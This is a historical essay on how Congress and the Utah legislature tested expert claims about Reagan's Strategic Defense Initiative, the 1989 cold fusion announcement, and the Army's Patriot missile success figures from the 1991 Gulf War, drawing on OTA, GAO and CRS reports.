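Supporters of SDI often compared it to the atomic bomb and the moon landings, which sceptics had also doubted. Carter replied that those projects had to overcome only nature, which doesn't change its behaviour to defeat an engineer. He conceded that nobody could prove a perfect defence impossible, but concluded that the prospect was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He took no position on less ambitious defences and set out the arguments on each side.

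He also wrote that this appeared to be the consensus among informed members of the defence technical community. He thanked some thirty people for their help, including officials at the weapons laboratories, but did not say how he had determined this. A legislator could have asked him for names, as Fulbright had asked Laird.

Carter also compared officials' statements about the programme's goal. Four days after Reagan's speech, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had said the defences would be "thoroughly reliable and total". William Taft, the department's general counsel, later wrote that the purpose was to deter war, and that describing it as saving lives in wartime departed from that goal. As with Safeguard, people could see that officials disagreed about the weapon's purpose without knowing any physics.

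### The request to withdraw it

On June 4, 1984, Taft, by then deputy secretary of defence, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Three groups had written technical criticisms: a team in the Pentagon's SDI office, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the scientists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz. The SDI office and Los Alamos had a stake in the programme.

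Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who helped invent the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief. They praised Carter's study and advised Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it. He refused the Pentagon's request.

Warner's paper for the Heritage Foundation appeared that November. He granted that OTA's quality controls as a whole seemed as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. His objections concerned what happened when OTA went around them:

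- **The board had no say.** Its members received the paper on April 23, the day before Pressler released it. It had cost $29,700, just $300 below the amount at which Gibbons needed the board's permission. Gibbons then read long passages aloud at the Senate hearing, and politicians and journalists treated one consultant's opinion as OTA's official verdict.
- **It may have revealed secrets.** An Army official told Carter and Peter Sharfman, his OTA supervisor, that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. They never asked the SDI office to clear it, and apparently did not consult the Energy Department.
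- **OTA chose an opponent to write it.** Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI. OTA's own advisory council was unhappy with the study and told Gibbons not to let it happen again.
- **The reviewers were not independent.** Warner described all three as unsympathetic to strategic defence.
- **The bias was continuing.** At an OTA workshop on arms control in space, Warner counted one clear sympathiser with strategic defence among some two dozen participants. He wrote that critics of SDI outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one on the panel for the full assessment, whose project director, Thomas Karas, had written a book doubting that space lasers could protect the country.

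The complaint about the board seems right. Carter's preface explained that a background paper was not a full assessment, but few people outside Congress would know the difference, and Gibbons blurred the distinction at the hearing. OTA had won trust through its procedure, then published a paper under its name that had not gone through that procedure.

The complaint about secrets is harder to judge. Carter wrote that he could give an adequate account without classified details, because the important points rested on well-known physics. A Defense Department inquiry found that nobody at the Pentagon was deliberately at fault. The FBI would not investigate without a request from the board or an affected agency, and the Pentagon was reluctant to make one because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public.

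Warner's complaint about the reviewers was stronger than he realised. Carter had thanked Kent, among others, for helping with the research, so Kent was reviewing work in which he had played some part. Warner's evidence against Townes was weaker. He cited a newspaper article, which Carter had also used, in which Townes called a perfect defence "quite impractical". That is an opinion about Carter's main question, but Townes also often advised Weinberger. Reviewers with no opinion on the subject would have been hard to find, but OTA could have answered the complaint by adding one who supported SDI and publishing all the reviews.

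Warner's paper has a larger gap. It discusses Carter's associates at length, names his technical critics and calls their work exhaustive, but does not describe any error they found. A legislator could not tell from the paper whether Carter's argument was wrong.

Of Warner's ten proposed reforms, one of the best would have required OTA to print an agency's comments as an appendix whenever a study relied on that agency's information, as GAO already did. Readers could then have compared the Pentagon's objections with the passages they concerned. Warner also wanted advisory panels to be able to veto all or part of a report, which could have let contractors on a panel suppress findings that threatened their contracts. And he wanted the board's members to approve panels and reviewers, which would have restored much of the political control that OTA had escaped in the late 1970s.

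### The 1985 assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published its full study, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, in September 1985. OTA wrote that it wanted "to illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. The study set out four main arguments for SDI and four against, and described several possible research programmes without choosing one.

The published list of panel members does not settle Warner's claim about a four-to-one majority, because the panel may have changed after he wrote and he did not explain how he had classified people. Six of the 21 members worked for the three aerospace companies or the three weapons laboratories, and another, Seitz, had signed the letter attacking Carter's paper. Carter was also on the panel. An evenly split panel might not have been fair either. If most specialists doubt a claim, it makes the question look more open than it is,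 although the minority will see a panel that reflects the profession as stacked.

OTA was cautious about policy but blunt about the central technical question, concluding that assured survival of the American population "appears impossible to achieve if the Soviets are determined to deny it". Carter's paper, which the Pentagon had asked OTA to withdraw, had reached a similar main conclusion, and OTA added that the Reagan administration now seemed to agree. OTA also reported that existing technology could probably make a Soviet attack on missile silos much more costly, a finding SDI's opponents would have liked less.

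This suggests that neutrality did not make OTA vague about technical matters. It declined to say whether the country should pursue SDI, but it did say which goal was out of reach. The effect on policy may have been small, because readers could find support for either side in the two lists of arguments.

OTA depended on the executive for much of its evidence. The CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984) records that the CIA briefed Sharfman, Karas and a colleague that September. Yet the administration refused to give Congress one of the three reports it had prepared after Reagan's speech, despite OTA's legal right to ask for information.

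### Survivability and software

Later in 1985 Congress ordered a second study to determine whether a defence in space could survive an attack on itself and whether anyone could write the software to run it. In the autumn of 1986, the SDI office began to study how to build the system in phases, starting in the 1990s with rockets that would collide with missiles and warheads.

The panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) again included people who strongly disagreed. Among them were David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could ever trust the software, and Gerold Yonas, a former chief scientist of the SDI office. The office's current chief scientist attended as an observer, and OTA printed the office's replies inside several of its findings, which partly matched Warner's proposal.

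OTA finished a classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what the public could read. The SDI office helped produce a complete unclassified text, but the department withheld the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and the system's survival. OTA published those chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions, and complained that the decision "stifles rational public debate".

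OTA found that the first phase might stop anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. Ground-launched nuclear weapons could threaten the satellites, and the Soviet Union could have many such weapons by the mid-1990s. The SDI office replied that it could protect the satellites adequately. OTA also found that the office had assumed in its analyses that American technology would stay ahead, and that neither the office nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had similar defences in space. A committee could have checked this last finding by asking the office for any such study.

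The software argument was less familiar to Congress. Engineers make large programs dependable by using them for years and repairing what fails, as telephone companies had done with the long-distance network. Missile defence software could not be made dependable this way, because its first real use would probably be its only one. Peacetime tests could not reproduce a full nuclear attack by an enemy trying to surprise the defenders. OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, of a catastrophic failure in the first battle. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance, and admitted that the threshold was arbitrary.

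SDI officials answered that the country already relied on weapons it had never fully tested, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defence system. This is a fair reply to demands for a complete test before deployment. But Minuteman's computers do not have to recognise enemy decoys, and OTA found that no existing system was a good model for the new one.

Reports of the finding overstated it. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* said the system would "likely" fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* discussed the finding under the heading "Incorrect Assertions". Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, the physicist and former congressman, defended that work in 2016, saying OTA's staff could see that the system would fall short of its supporters' promises,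 "so they said so".

### What a balanced panel could catch

OTA's method was good at exposing assumptions. The SDI office wanted the country to commit to the first phase before anyone knew whether later phases would work. OTA listed what a person would have to believe for this to be rational: that engineers would solve the remaining problems later, that a defence that would lose value over time was still worth having, or that the Soviet Union would agree to cut its missiles. A senator could consider each of these beliefs without training in physics.

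A panel of opponents and supporters is well placed to find such assumptions, because each side knows where the other's argument is weak. One-sided claims are also riskier on such a panel. Garwin could challenge an SDI official who exaggerated a laser's progress, and people who had built lasers could challenge Garwin's doubts. OTA's staff still had the final say, however, and the policy analyst Richard Sclove later argued that their reports sometimes presented value judgments as objective.

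Balancing a panel's membership does much less to catch a mistake that no member has reason to look for. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, a professional association of physicists, published a study of beam weapons. Although his laboratory had an interest in the subject, the Los Alamos physicist Gregory Canavan found numerical errors that the panel of eminent physicists had missed. He told Physics Today (1987), "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math." Adding members with different opinions would have helped only if one of them had redone the calculation.

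OTA's 1988 study assumed that the Soviet Union would survive, a belief so widely shared that even hostile critics didn't question it. The study described defences that might be ready between 1995 and 2015, all of them against Soviet missiles. Its workshop on how the Soviet Union would respond included specialists from the CIA, the State Department and the RAND Corporation. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The United States never built the system that OTA had assessed, so nobody learned whether the software would have failed.

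## Cold fusion before Congress and the Utah legislature, 1989

At a press conference in Salt Lake City on March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, in England, said they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop glass cell. Other laboratories could start testing this claim within days, whereas testing OTA's conclusions about missile defence would have required a nuclear war.

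Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Nuclei repel each other, so conventional fusion researchers used large machines to heat them to 100 million degrees or more. Pons and Fleischmann instead passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into a palladium rod, where they believed some of the nuclei fused. Their main evidence was that they measured more energy coming out of the cell as heat than the current put in. Fleischmann said the excess was about 100 times what any chemical reaction could supply.

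Physicists already knew what deuterium fusion should produce. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, gives the energies. One common reaction makes a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV). The other makes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and releases 4.03 MeV. The two occur about equally often, so there should be one neutron for every 7.3 MeV of heat. One MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so a cell giving off 10 watts of fusion heat should emit:

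10 ÷ (7.3 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 8.5 trillion neutrons per second

Pons acknowledged that the heat he and Fleischmann reported was roughly a billion times too large for the neutrons and tritium they had found, and that fusion producing that much heat should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. He concluded that an unknown nuclear reaction was producing the heat, but they might also have measured the heat wrongly.

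The University of Utah had a large stake in whether cold fusion worked. It had applied for patents, and its president, Chase Peterson, wanted a research institute costing at least $100 million.

### Utah's conditions

Utah's legislature acted first. The Deseret News article *Fletcher Will Direct U Fusion Program* reports that legislative leaders opposed a special session on a Monday and agreed to one the next day, after a briefing. The legislature met on April 7, fifteen days after the press conference, and approved $5 million. Only one senator and two representatives voted against the funding, saying it was too early.

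The Utah legislature attached conditions to the $5 million it approved for cold fusion research, according to Deseret News' *fusion funds utah legislature oks 5 million to further breakthrough research*. Nobody could spend the money on research until independent experiments had confirmed the claim. A council appointed by the governor had to set a deadline for confirmation, after which any unspent money would go back to the state. The bill originally provided for a council of four scientists and three business developers. Senators feared that this group might be too eager to spend, so they added two members of the public.

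The legislature sensibly made the money depend on what other scientists found, so members who knew no physics did not have to decide whether Pons and Fleischmann were right. But it also provided $500,000 for patents and legal work, and made it a crime to disclose technical information from the council's closed meetings. Patents give inventors a reason to withhold details that other scientists need to repeat an experiment.

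### The hearing in Washington

On April 6 a House energy subcommittee voted to shift $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion. The full science committee held a hearing on April 26, and the transcript, *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1989), shows that many members were hopeful. The chairman, Robert Roe, said they might be witnessing "the cold fusion revolution".

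Peterson, who also sat on OTA's advisory council, asked for $25 million in federal money towards the institute. He wanted to start engineering and commercial development while scientists were still confirming the discovery. His unpaid consultant, Ira Magaziner, argued that the possible gain justified the risk. He said the country would lose a few hundred thousand dollars if the claim collapsed within a month, and a couple of million if that took a year. If the claim was true and the United States waited, he said, Japan or Europe could take an industry worth billions.

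Magaziner never estimated the chance that the cold fusion claim was true, so his argument would support almost any claim that promised a large enough benefit. He also compared immediate funding with a delay of a year or more, but several scientists testified later that day that a few months of testing should give a fairly firm answer, and some tests would take only a week. Don Ritter, a Republican with a background in materials science, asked why cold fusion deserved priority over superconductors or high-definition television. Magaziner replied that the people in Utah were organised and ready to start, without claiming that cold fusion was more important.

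Members asked some good questions. George Brown wanted to know why the chemists had announced their results before publication, and whether a lack of data had kept others from repeating the work. Fleischmann said the chemists' preliminary paper contained enough data for "a cool and collected" reader. Marilyn Lloyd, who chaired the energy subcommittee, pointed out that many national laboratories had failed to reproduce the results, and urged the chemists to invite one of them to Utah. Sid Morrison suggested repeating the experiment in front of knowledgeable critics. Pons replied that he was preparing a working cell for the Los Alamos laboratory to examine and take away.

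Peterson told Lloyd that the patents might hold up information for hours or days, but not for weeks or months. In a written answer after the hearing, the university said that its patent lawyers had advised it not to share results with other laboratories until it had filed an application covering those results. Both statements can be true, but the second is more useful for understanding why replication was going badly.

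Members could also have asked which figures the chemists had measured. The Deseret News had reported that the experiment gave off four times the energy needed to start it. Fleischmann showed the committee a figure of about eight times, but stressed that it was a projection for a cell of a different design. He expected the systems the chemists were studying to be "about the break-even point".

The sceptics spoke late, and by the time Ronald Ballinger of MIT testified, votes on the House floor had nearly emptied the room. His team had found no excess heat and, using radiation detectors at least ten times more sensitive than Utah's, no neutrons. He complained that scientists were getting their experimental details from *The Wall Street Journal*.

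### A test that laypeople could follow

Daniel Decker, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, explained why the theoretical argument could not help the committee. The chemists were sure that no chemical reaction could produce so much heat, while physicists were just as sure that no known nuclear reaction could produce it with so few neutrons. Members of Congress could not judge between them, but they could tell whether a second laboratory had built the same cell and got the same heat.

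Replication also makes the experts' interests less important. Dana Rohrabacher suggested that some critics feared losing their government grants. This was a reasonable suspicion, since the subcommittee wanted to take its $5 million from conventional fusion. But Michael Saltmarsh of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that four groups there, from many disciplines outside conventional fusion, had tried at least a dozen versions of the experiment and found no excess heat or radiation.

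Harold Furth, who directed Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, had an obvious interest in conventional fusion, but his proposals were the most useful of the day because others could carry them out without trusting him. One was to repeat the experiment with ordinary water, which contains very little deuterium. If the heat came from deuterium fusion, most of it should disappear. Fleischmann had declined to discuss ordinary water when a member asked about it, and Furth called this "The Case of the Missing Control Experiment".

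Furth's second test was to cut up and number some used palladium rods, including a few that had produced no heat. The experimenters would list how much heat each rod had given off, and another laboratory would list how much helium each contained, since theorists could not see how fusion could produce so much heat without leaving either helium or detectable radiation. If fusion was the source, the rods that had given off more heat should contain more helium, and any member of the committee could have checked this by comparing the two lists.

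The committee also heard from Robert Huggins of Stanford, who had apparently succeeded. He had compared heavy water with ordinary water and found excess heat only in the heavy water, equal to 14 percent of the power supplied in one series of experiments. He had not looked for fusion products, and he saved the experimental details for a scientific meeting that evening. Furth said that another professor had found excess heat only in ordinary water, and that many others had found none in either.

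Huggins thought others had failed partly because of how they prepared their palladium. Fleischmann said the experiments took months and that some critics had used unsuitable equipment. Such explanations can be right, since difficult experiments do fail in unskilled hands, and Saltmarsh admitted that his groups might have missed some important feature. But a claimant can also use them to defend a false claim indefinitely. A lay overseer can limit this by asking the claimant beforehand which failure would count against the claim. Lloyd came close when she asked whether failures elsewhere would detract from the chemists' work. Fleischmann replied that he would worry if others could not reproduce the results in his own apparatus.

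Near the end of the hearing, Steven Schiff, a new member from New Mexico, asked the scientists what they would do in the members' place. Decker wanted more confirmation first. Saltmarsh thought two or three months would be enough. Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young, said "Amen". Jones claimed to have produced cold fusion himself, at about a trillionth of a watt, so he had less reason than most to dismiss the idea. Furth advised pressing for verification and leaving large commitments until later.

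### The results come in

The evidence soon turned against cold fusion. A written statement to the April hearing mentioned that some scientists had retracted early confirmations. In May, physicists criticised Utah's gamma-ray data, which were supposed to show neutrons striking the surrounding water. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) lists their objections: the peak was too narrow for the instrument, an expected accompanying feature was missing, and the chemists had calculated 40 times too many neutrons from the peak. In a written answer that month, Furth told the House committee that Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, had also obtained negative results. Fleischmann had given Harwell advice and materials, so its results were harder to blame on poor technique.

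The energy secretary, James Watkins, had meanwhile asked his department's outside advisers to investigate. In June, national laboratories sent the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) papers that included a summary from Sandia, in New Mexico. Sandia had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons. Its detectors had registered apparent bursts of neutrons in cells modelled on Jones's. Its researchers classed these as false positives, though a laboratory that stopped at the first burst might have announced it as a confirmation.

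The advisers' panel wrote in a July draft that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. It reached similar conclusions in November. The Los Angeles Times' *No to Cold Fusion Funding* reports that the panel thought some puzzling questions deserved more research, but opposed special funds, programmes or research centres. Energy Department staff agreed with the main recommendations in a memo of March 1990.

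Congress never funded the institute. Physics Today reported in December 1989 that the full House committee had refused even the subcommittee's $5 million transfer.

### What became of Utah's money

Utah's council had much the same evidence as the federal panel but reached a different decision. In July, the same month as the panel's draft, it voted unanimously to release $4.5 million, subject to a review of the university's budget (Los Angeles Times, *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds*). The council's chairman, Raymond Hixson, later said the law had obliged it to release the money because there was evidence of excess heat, whether or not fusion had caused it (Deseret News, *State Fusion Official Lambastes U Procedure*). Several researchers had reported heat, although one at the university had withdrawn his confirmation. Hixson added that the council had "no real independent means to verify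 anything".

Utah's safeguard therefore failed because of how the law defined success. Heat was the easiest part of the claim to get wrong, and the law did not require evidence of neutrons or helium, which would have pointed to fusion. It also did not provide for a test by a laboratory of the council's choosing, or set a rule for weighing a few positive reports against many negative ones.

The National Cold Fusion Institute opened in August 1989. A later review by four American and Canadian scientists found evidence of excess heat in the Utah work but no proof that fusion had produced it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. The outside grants the institute was counting on never came. The Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies* describes the institute's closure on June 30, 1991, and Peterson's resignation after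 a dispute over an "anonymous" $500,000 donation. A later document from the Utah Legislature reported that the state's money was gone and the university still held the patents, and concluded that a performance audit of the council was no longer needed.

As the council wound up the institute, Hixson said he wished the state were only then starting to spend its $5 million, because researchers by then had a better idea of what to study. The Energy Department reviewed the evidence again in 2004. Its reviewers split about evenly on whether the evidence for excess heat was compelling, but most did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive. In 2019 a research team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that several years of experiments had produced no evidence of cold fusion. A small group of researchers still pursues the subject, but nobody has produced a cell that gives excess heat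 reliably enough for sceptics to test at will.

### Delay and its limits

Congress did better than Utah partly because it was slow. Brown told the hearing that his colleagues considered it hasty to finish anything within two years. The delay did little harm because universities and national laboratories were already testing the claim with existing funds. If nobody had been testing it, Congress would have learned nothing by waiting, and a small grant for independent tests would have been more useful than either waiting or funding a $25 million institute.

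Waiting would also have been harder to justify if people had needed the answer urgently, or if each attempt to repeat the experiment had cost as much as a reactor. Many claims that legislatures hear cannot be tested by repetition. For example, nobody could repeat the 1991 Gulf War to check the Army's report of how many Iraqi missiles its Patriot interceptors had stopped, so anyone who doubted the figure had to examine the records.

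## The audit of the Patriot missile's record in the Gulf War

On February 15, 1991, four weeks into the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory in Massachusetts that built the Patriot missile. He told the workers that Patriot was "41 for 42", meaning it had engaged 42 of Iraq's Scud missiles and intercepted 41. In March the Army told a House committee the figure was 45 out of 47, or 96 percent. Steven Hildreth, a defence specialist at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), collected these and many similar statements in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992).

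Nobody had used a missile defence system in combat before, and several groups gained from Patriot's apparent success. Raytheon was the country's fifth-largest defence contractor, and its spokesman called Patriot "very, very important" to its finances, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The Army wanted money to improve the system. Henry Cooper, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), told a House committee that it was hard to imagine a better validation of the president's plans for SDI, although SDI had not developed Patriot.

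The official success rate then fell in stages. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) gives the overall figures for March 1991, May 1991 and April 1992. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, gave the separate figures for May 1991.

| Date of claim | Saudi Arabia (%) | Israel (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
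| March 1991 | not given | not given | 96 |
| May 1991 | 89 | 44 | 69 |
| December 1991 to February 1992 | over 80 | over 50 | about 70 |
| April 1992 | 70 | 40 | 59 |

The overall success rate depends heavily on the rate in Saudi Arabia, where about 28 of the 44 or so engagements took place. At the April 1992 rates, Patriot succeeded in about 20 of the 28 engagements there and 6 of the 16 in Israel, for a total of 26 out of 44, or 59 percent.

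### Why nobody knew the score

Officials did not always mean the same thing by success. Bush counted interceptions, and he told the Raytheon workers that not every interception destroyed its target completely. In its later studies, the U.S. Army counted as successes both "warhead kills", in which Patriot destroyed the warhead or turned it into a dud, and "mission kills", in which Patriot diverted the Scud so that it did no significant damage in the defended area. Israeli officials counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, even when a diverted Scud blew up in a field, which the U.S. Army could count as a success.

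A Patriot attacked a Scud by exploding nearby and throwing out roughly a thousand metal fragments, which had a good chance of disabling the warhead only if the explosion was within about 10 metres. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to give it more range, and the altered missiles tended to break apart as they came down, so the warhead fell among pieces of the missile. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war went after debris or false targets.

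The crews' screens were misleading too. A symbol for a probable kill appeared when a Patriot exploded at about the expected place and time, whether or not it had damaged anything. The programme's chief engineer told auditors that the fuse could set off the missile at up to six times the distance needed for a kill, and the computer would still record a kill.

Recordings would have helped, but Patriot units did not normally run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the recorders would make the system malfunction. Crews used them in only three of the roughly 47 engagements, according to *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot During the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993). In the other engagements, an operator under attack had to press a button to print what the radar was tracking.

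The Israelis did collect some data, and in February 1991 they warned the Army that Patriot became less accurate after eight hours of continuous running. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* reports that on February 25 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when its computer looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

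After the war, nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices assessed the missile's record, with help from Raytheon. By April 1992 the Army had paid the company $520,000 for this analysis. Congress was again relying on advisers with a stake in the result, and the Army kept secret both the studies and its verdict on each Scud.

### Tracing the claims to the records

John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and one of its subcommittees decided to examine the evidence. The Army briefed congressional staff in January 1992, then met them in Huntsville, Alabama, in February to show them its data on every engagement. CRS has no power to audit an agency on its own, but the subcommittee could ask for the Army's data books and have Hildreth examine them.

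Hildreth asked whether anyone should have high confidence in the Army's claim that Patriot had destroyed a large share of the warheads. He did not try to find out how well the missile had worked, which would have been much harder for an outsider. The Army had explained what evidence it was using for its claim and how, so he could check whether that evidence supported it.

Under the Army's six-step method, its analysts had to establish that a Scud had arrived, that Patriot could have engaged it, that Patriot had tracked the warhead, that a crew had fired, that an interception had occurred, and what the warhead had done on the ground. Some congressional staff thought this was no method at all, or just a way of making the best case. Hildreth accepted the method as stated and checked whether the Army had followed it.

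Only about a third of the claimed warhead kills had evidence for every step, and Hildreth found that this evidence was good enough in only one case. The Army said it had relied on battalion reports for about a quarter of its claimed kills, but its data books contained such reports for just one engagement. It had radar printouts for about a fifth of the claimed kills. Only one printout showed a Patriot detonating on its target, and it could not prove that the warhead was destroyed.

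The sources also contradicted each other. Reports from Patriot operators, or summaries of them, were available in about a third of cases. In one of these, the operators and the Army's analysts disagreed about whether an interception had occurred. The analysts relied heavily on a summary compiled by an Army office in Texas, but it conflicted with their verdicts in more than 40 percent of cases. They had no stated rule for choosing between sources. Hildreth thought one could argue that they had consistently settled gaps and contradictions in favour of a kill.

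In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter. Officers remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but the ship's radar tapes showed that it had been climbing. The case is a good example of why recordings should count for more than memory. For most Patriot engagements, there was no tape to check memories against.

The Army's most important assumption was that a lack of reported damage on the ground proved the warhead had not exploded. This is reasonable in the middle of Tel Aviv, but in about a fifth of the claimed kills, the warhead could have landed in open or thinly populated country, where it might have exploded without witnesses. Someone who had seen Iraqi warheads also told Hildreth that some contained only concrete, so a Scud might do no damage even if every Patriot missed it.

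One of the irregularities Hildreth found worked against the Army, which had scored an engagement as a failure when its own rules allowed it to be counted as a success. Still, he concluded that the Army lacked the data to claim high confidence, though he allowed that its figures "may yet be shown to be correct". At the subcommittee's hearing on April 7, 1992, he went a little further, testifying that the Army's own data would support a claim of only one warhead kill, as TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reported.

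GAO, which today also writes technology assessments for Congress, had compared the Army's two main sources with the records they were based on. At the same hearing, its director of Army issues presented his staff's findings (Davis 1992, *Operation Desert Storm*).

The first source, the summary from Texas, was a large spreadsheet that an Army manager had filled in from telephone calls during the war to keep himself and others at the Army's air defence school informed. Operators had several times reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. In other cases, the note of the call recorded that a Patriot had diverted the Scud, but the spreadsheet listed the warhead as destroyed. Some entries had no supporting record. The manager told GAO that these problems did not surprise him, because he had never meant anyone to use the spreadsheet to analyse Patriot's performance.

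The second source was a draft report on ground damage by an engineer from the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. He had worked alone in Saudi Arabia for 24 days and covered about a third of the engagements there, though the programme office cited his draft for all of them. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled in the crater and taken away the debris. One photograph that was supposed to show a warhead disabled by Patriot actually showed a fuel tank.

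Davis and his staff could do all this without understanding how a fuse works. They needed time, access to the records, and a claim specific enough to compare with them. They also needed the records to predate the dispute, as would anyone auditing an AI system's logs. Officials, who said they had noticed the weaknesses too, immediately responded by dropping the spreadsheet, collecting more records from individual units and sending a team to Israel. At the hearing, Major General Jay Garner announced the lower figures of 70 and 40 percent.

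### Nine percent supported

GAO then audited the revised study in its September 1992 report, *Operation Desert Storm*. It concentrated on the engagements in which the Army had high confidence of a warhead kill, about 25 percent of the total (11 of roughly 44). The programme's deputy manager explained that "high confidence" meant only that the scorers were more confident about these engagements than about the rest.

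GAO found strong evidence that Patriots had destroyed Scud warheads in about 9 percent of engagements, or four Scuds. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing dramatically and debris appearing after the interception. The evidence was weaker for another 16 percent, or seven Scuds, where, for example, a computer had recorded an interception and nobody had found damage on the ground. The Army claimed about 11 more warhead kills, in which its own scorers had less confidence.

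It is easy to misread this as a finding that Patriot hit 9 percent of its targets. Suppose that Patriots really destroyed 22 of the 44 warheads, but that a destroyed warhead had only an 18 percent chance of leaving strong evidence, because most came down in the sea or in desert that nobody searched. The auditors would expect to find strong evidence for:

22 × 0.18 ≈ 4 Scuds

Now suppose that Patriots destroyed only four warheads, and that all four left strong evidence:

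4 × 1 = 4 Scuds

The auditors would report 9 percent whether Patriot had destroyed half the warheads or fewer than a tenth. To tell which, they would need to know how often a real kill left strong evidence, and nobody knew this because there were no recordings or systematic searches. The subtitle of GAO's report states that the data do not exist to say conclusively how well Patriot performed.

The true success rate could also be lower than 9 percent, since strong evidence can be wrong. Conyers later wrote that in one case an Army officer thought a Patriot fragment had made a hole in a dud Scud, but nobody had tested the metal or recovered a fragment. Duds that no Patriot had engaged showed similar damage.

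People soon lost sight of the distinction. A summary of GAO's report refers to 9 percent of Patriot "launches" in one paragraph and 9 percent of engagements in the next, but 9 percent of 158 launches would be 14, not four. The House Committee on Government Operations wrote that there was a strong case that Patriots "hit only 9 percent" of the warheads they engaged. It added that they might have hit more, though the evidence for that was even weaker.

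A legislature should still give little weight to an unsupported claim, even one that may be true. The Army was using its figures to ask for money and to reassure soldiers who would depend on Patriot in the next war, so it was reasonable to expect the Army to produce the evidence. But showing that the figures were false required evidence from outside the Army's files.

### Damage in Israel

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and former Pentagon weapons adviser, had started the public dispute in the winter of 1991–92 with an article about damage in Israel. He found from Israeli press reports that the damage was greater after Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96 percent. Robert Stein, a Raytheon manager, published a rebuttal. A later, more detailed study by three other physicists supported Postol.

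Charles Zraket, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, defended Patriot before the subcommittee. He said that a Scud warhead could demolish almost any house, yet dozens had fallen on inhabited areas without catastrophic results, so common sense suggested that something was stopping them. Fewer than one Scud in four reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, but Lewis and Postol thought this was mainly because Scuds were so inaccurate.

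Stein also argued that Patriot had succeeded, because the coalition held together, Israel stayed out of the war and few civilians died. Postol agreed that Patriot had been a great psychological and political success. But Bush and the Army had made a different claim, and a missile could succeed psychologically and politically without hitting anything, as long as people believed it worked.

Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. On the first day of operations in Israel, batteries had reported hitting Scuds that then exploded on the ground. In 1993 Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's defence minister and chief of staff during the war, said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Israel has never published the studies behind these statements, but it had less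 stake in the results than Raytheon did.

### The television tapes

Postol next used television news footage. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992), his testimony at the April hearing, describes tapes that showed about 25 Patriots missing, most by hundreds of metres, and one hitting what might have been a fuel tank.

He then tested the claim of 80 percent success in Saudi Arabia. Crews had fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If each Patriot succeeded 42 percent of the time, all three would fail with a probability of:

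0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.2

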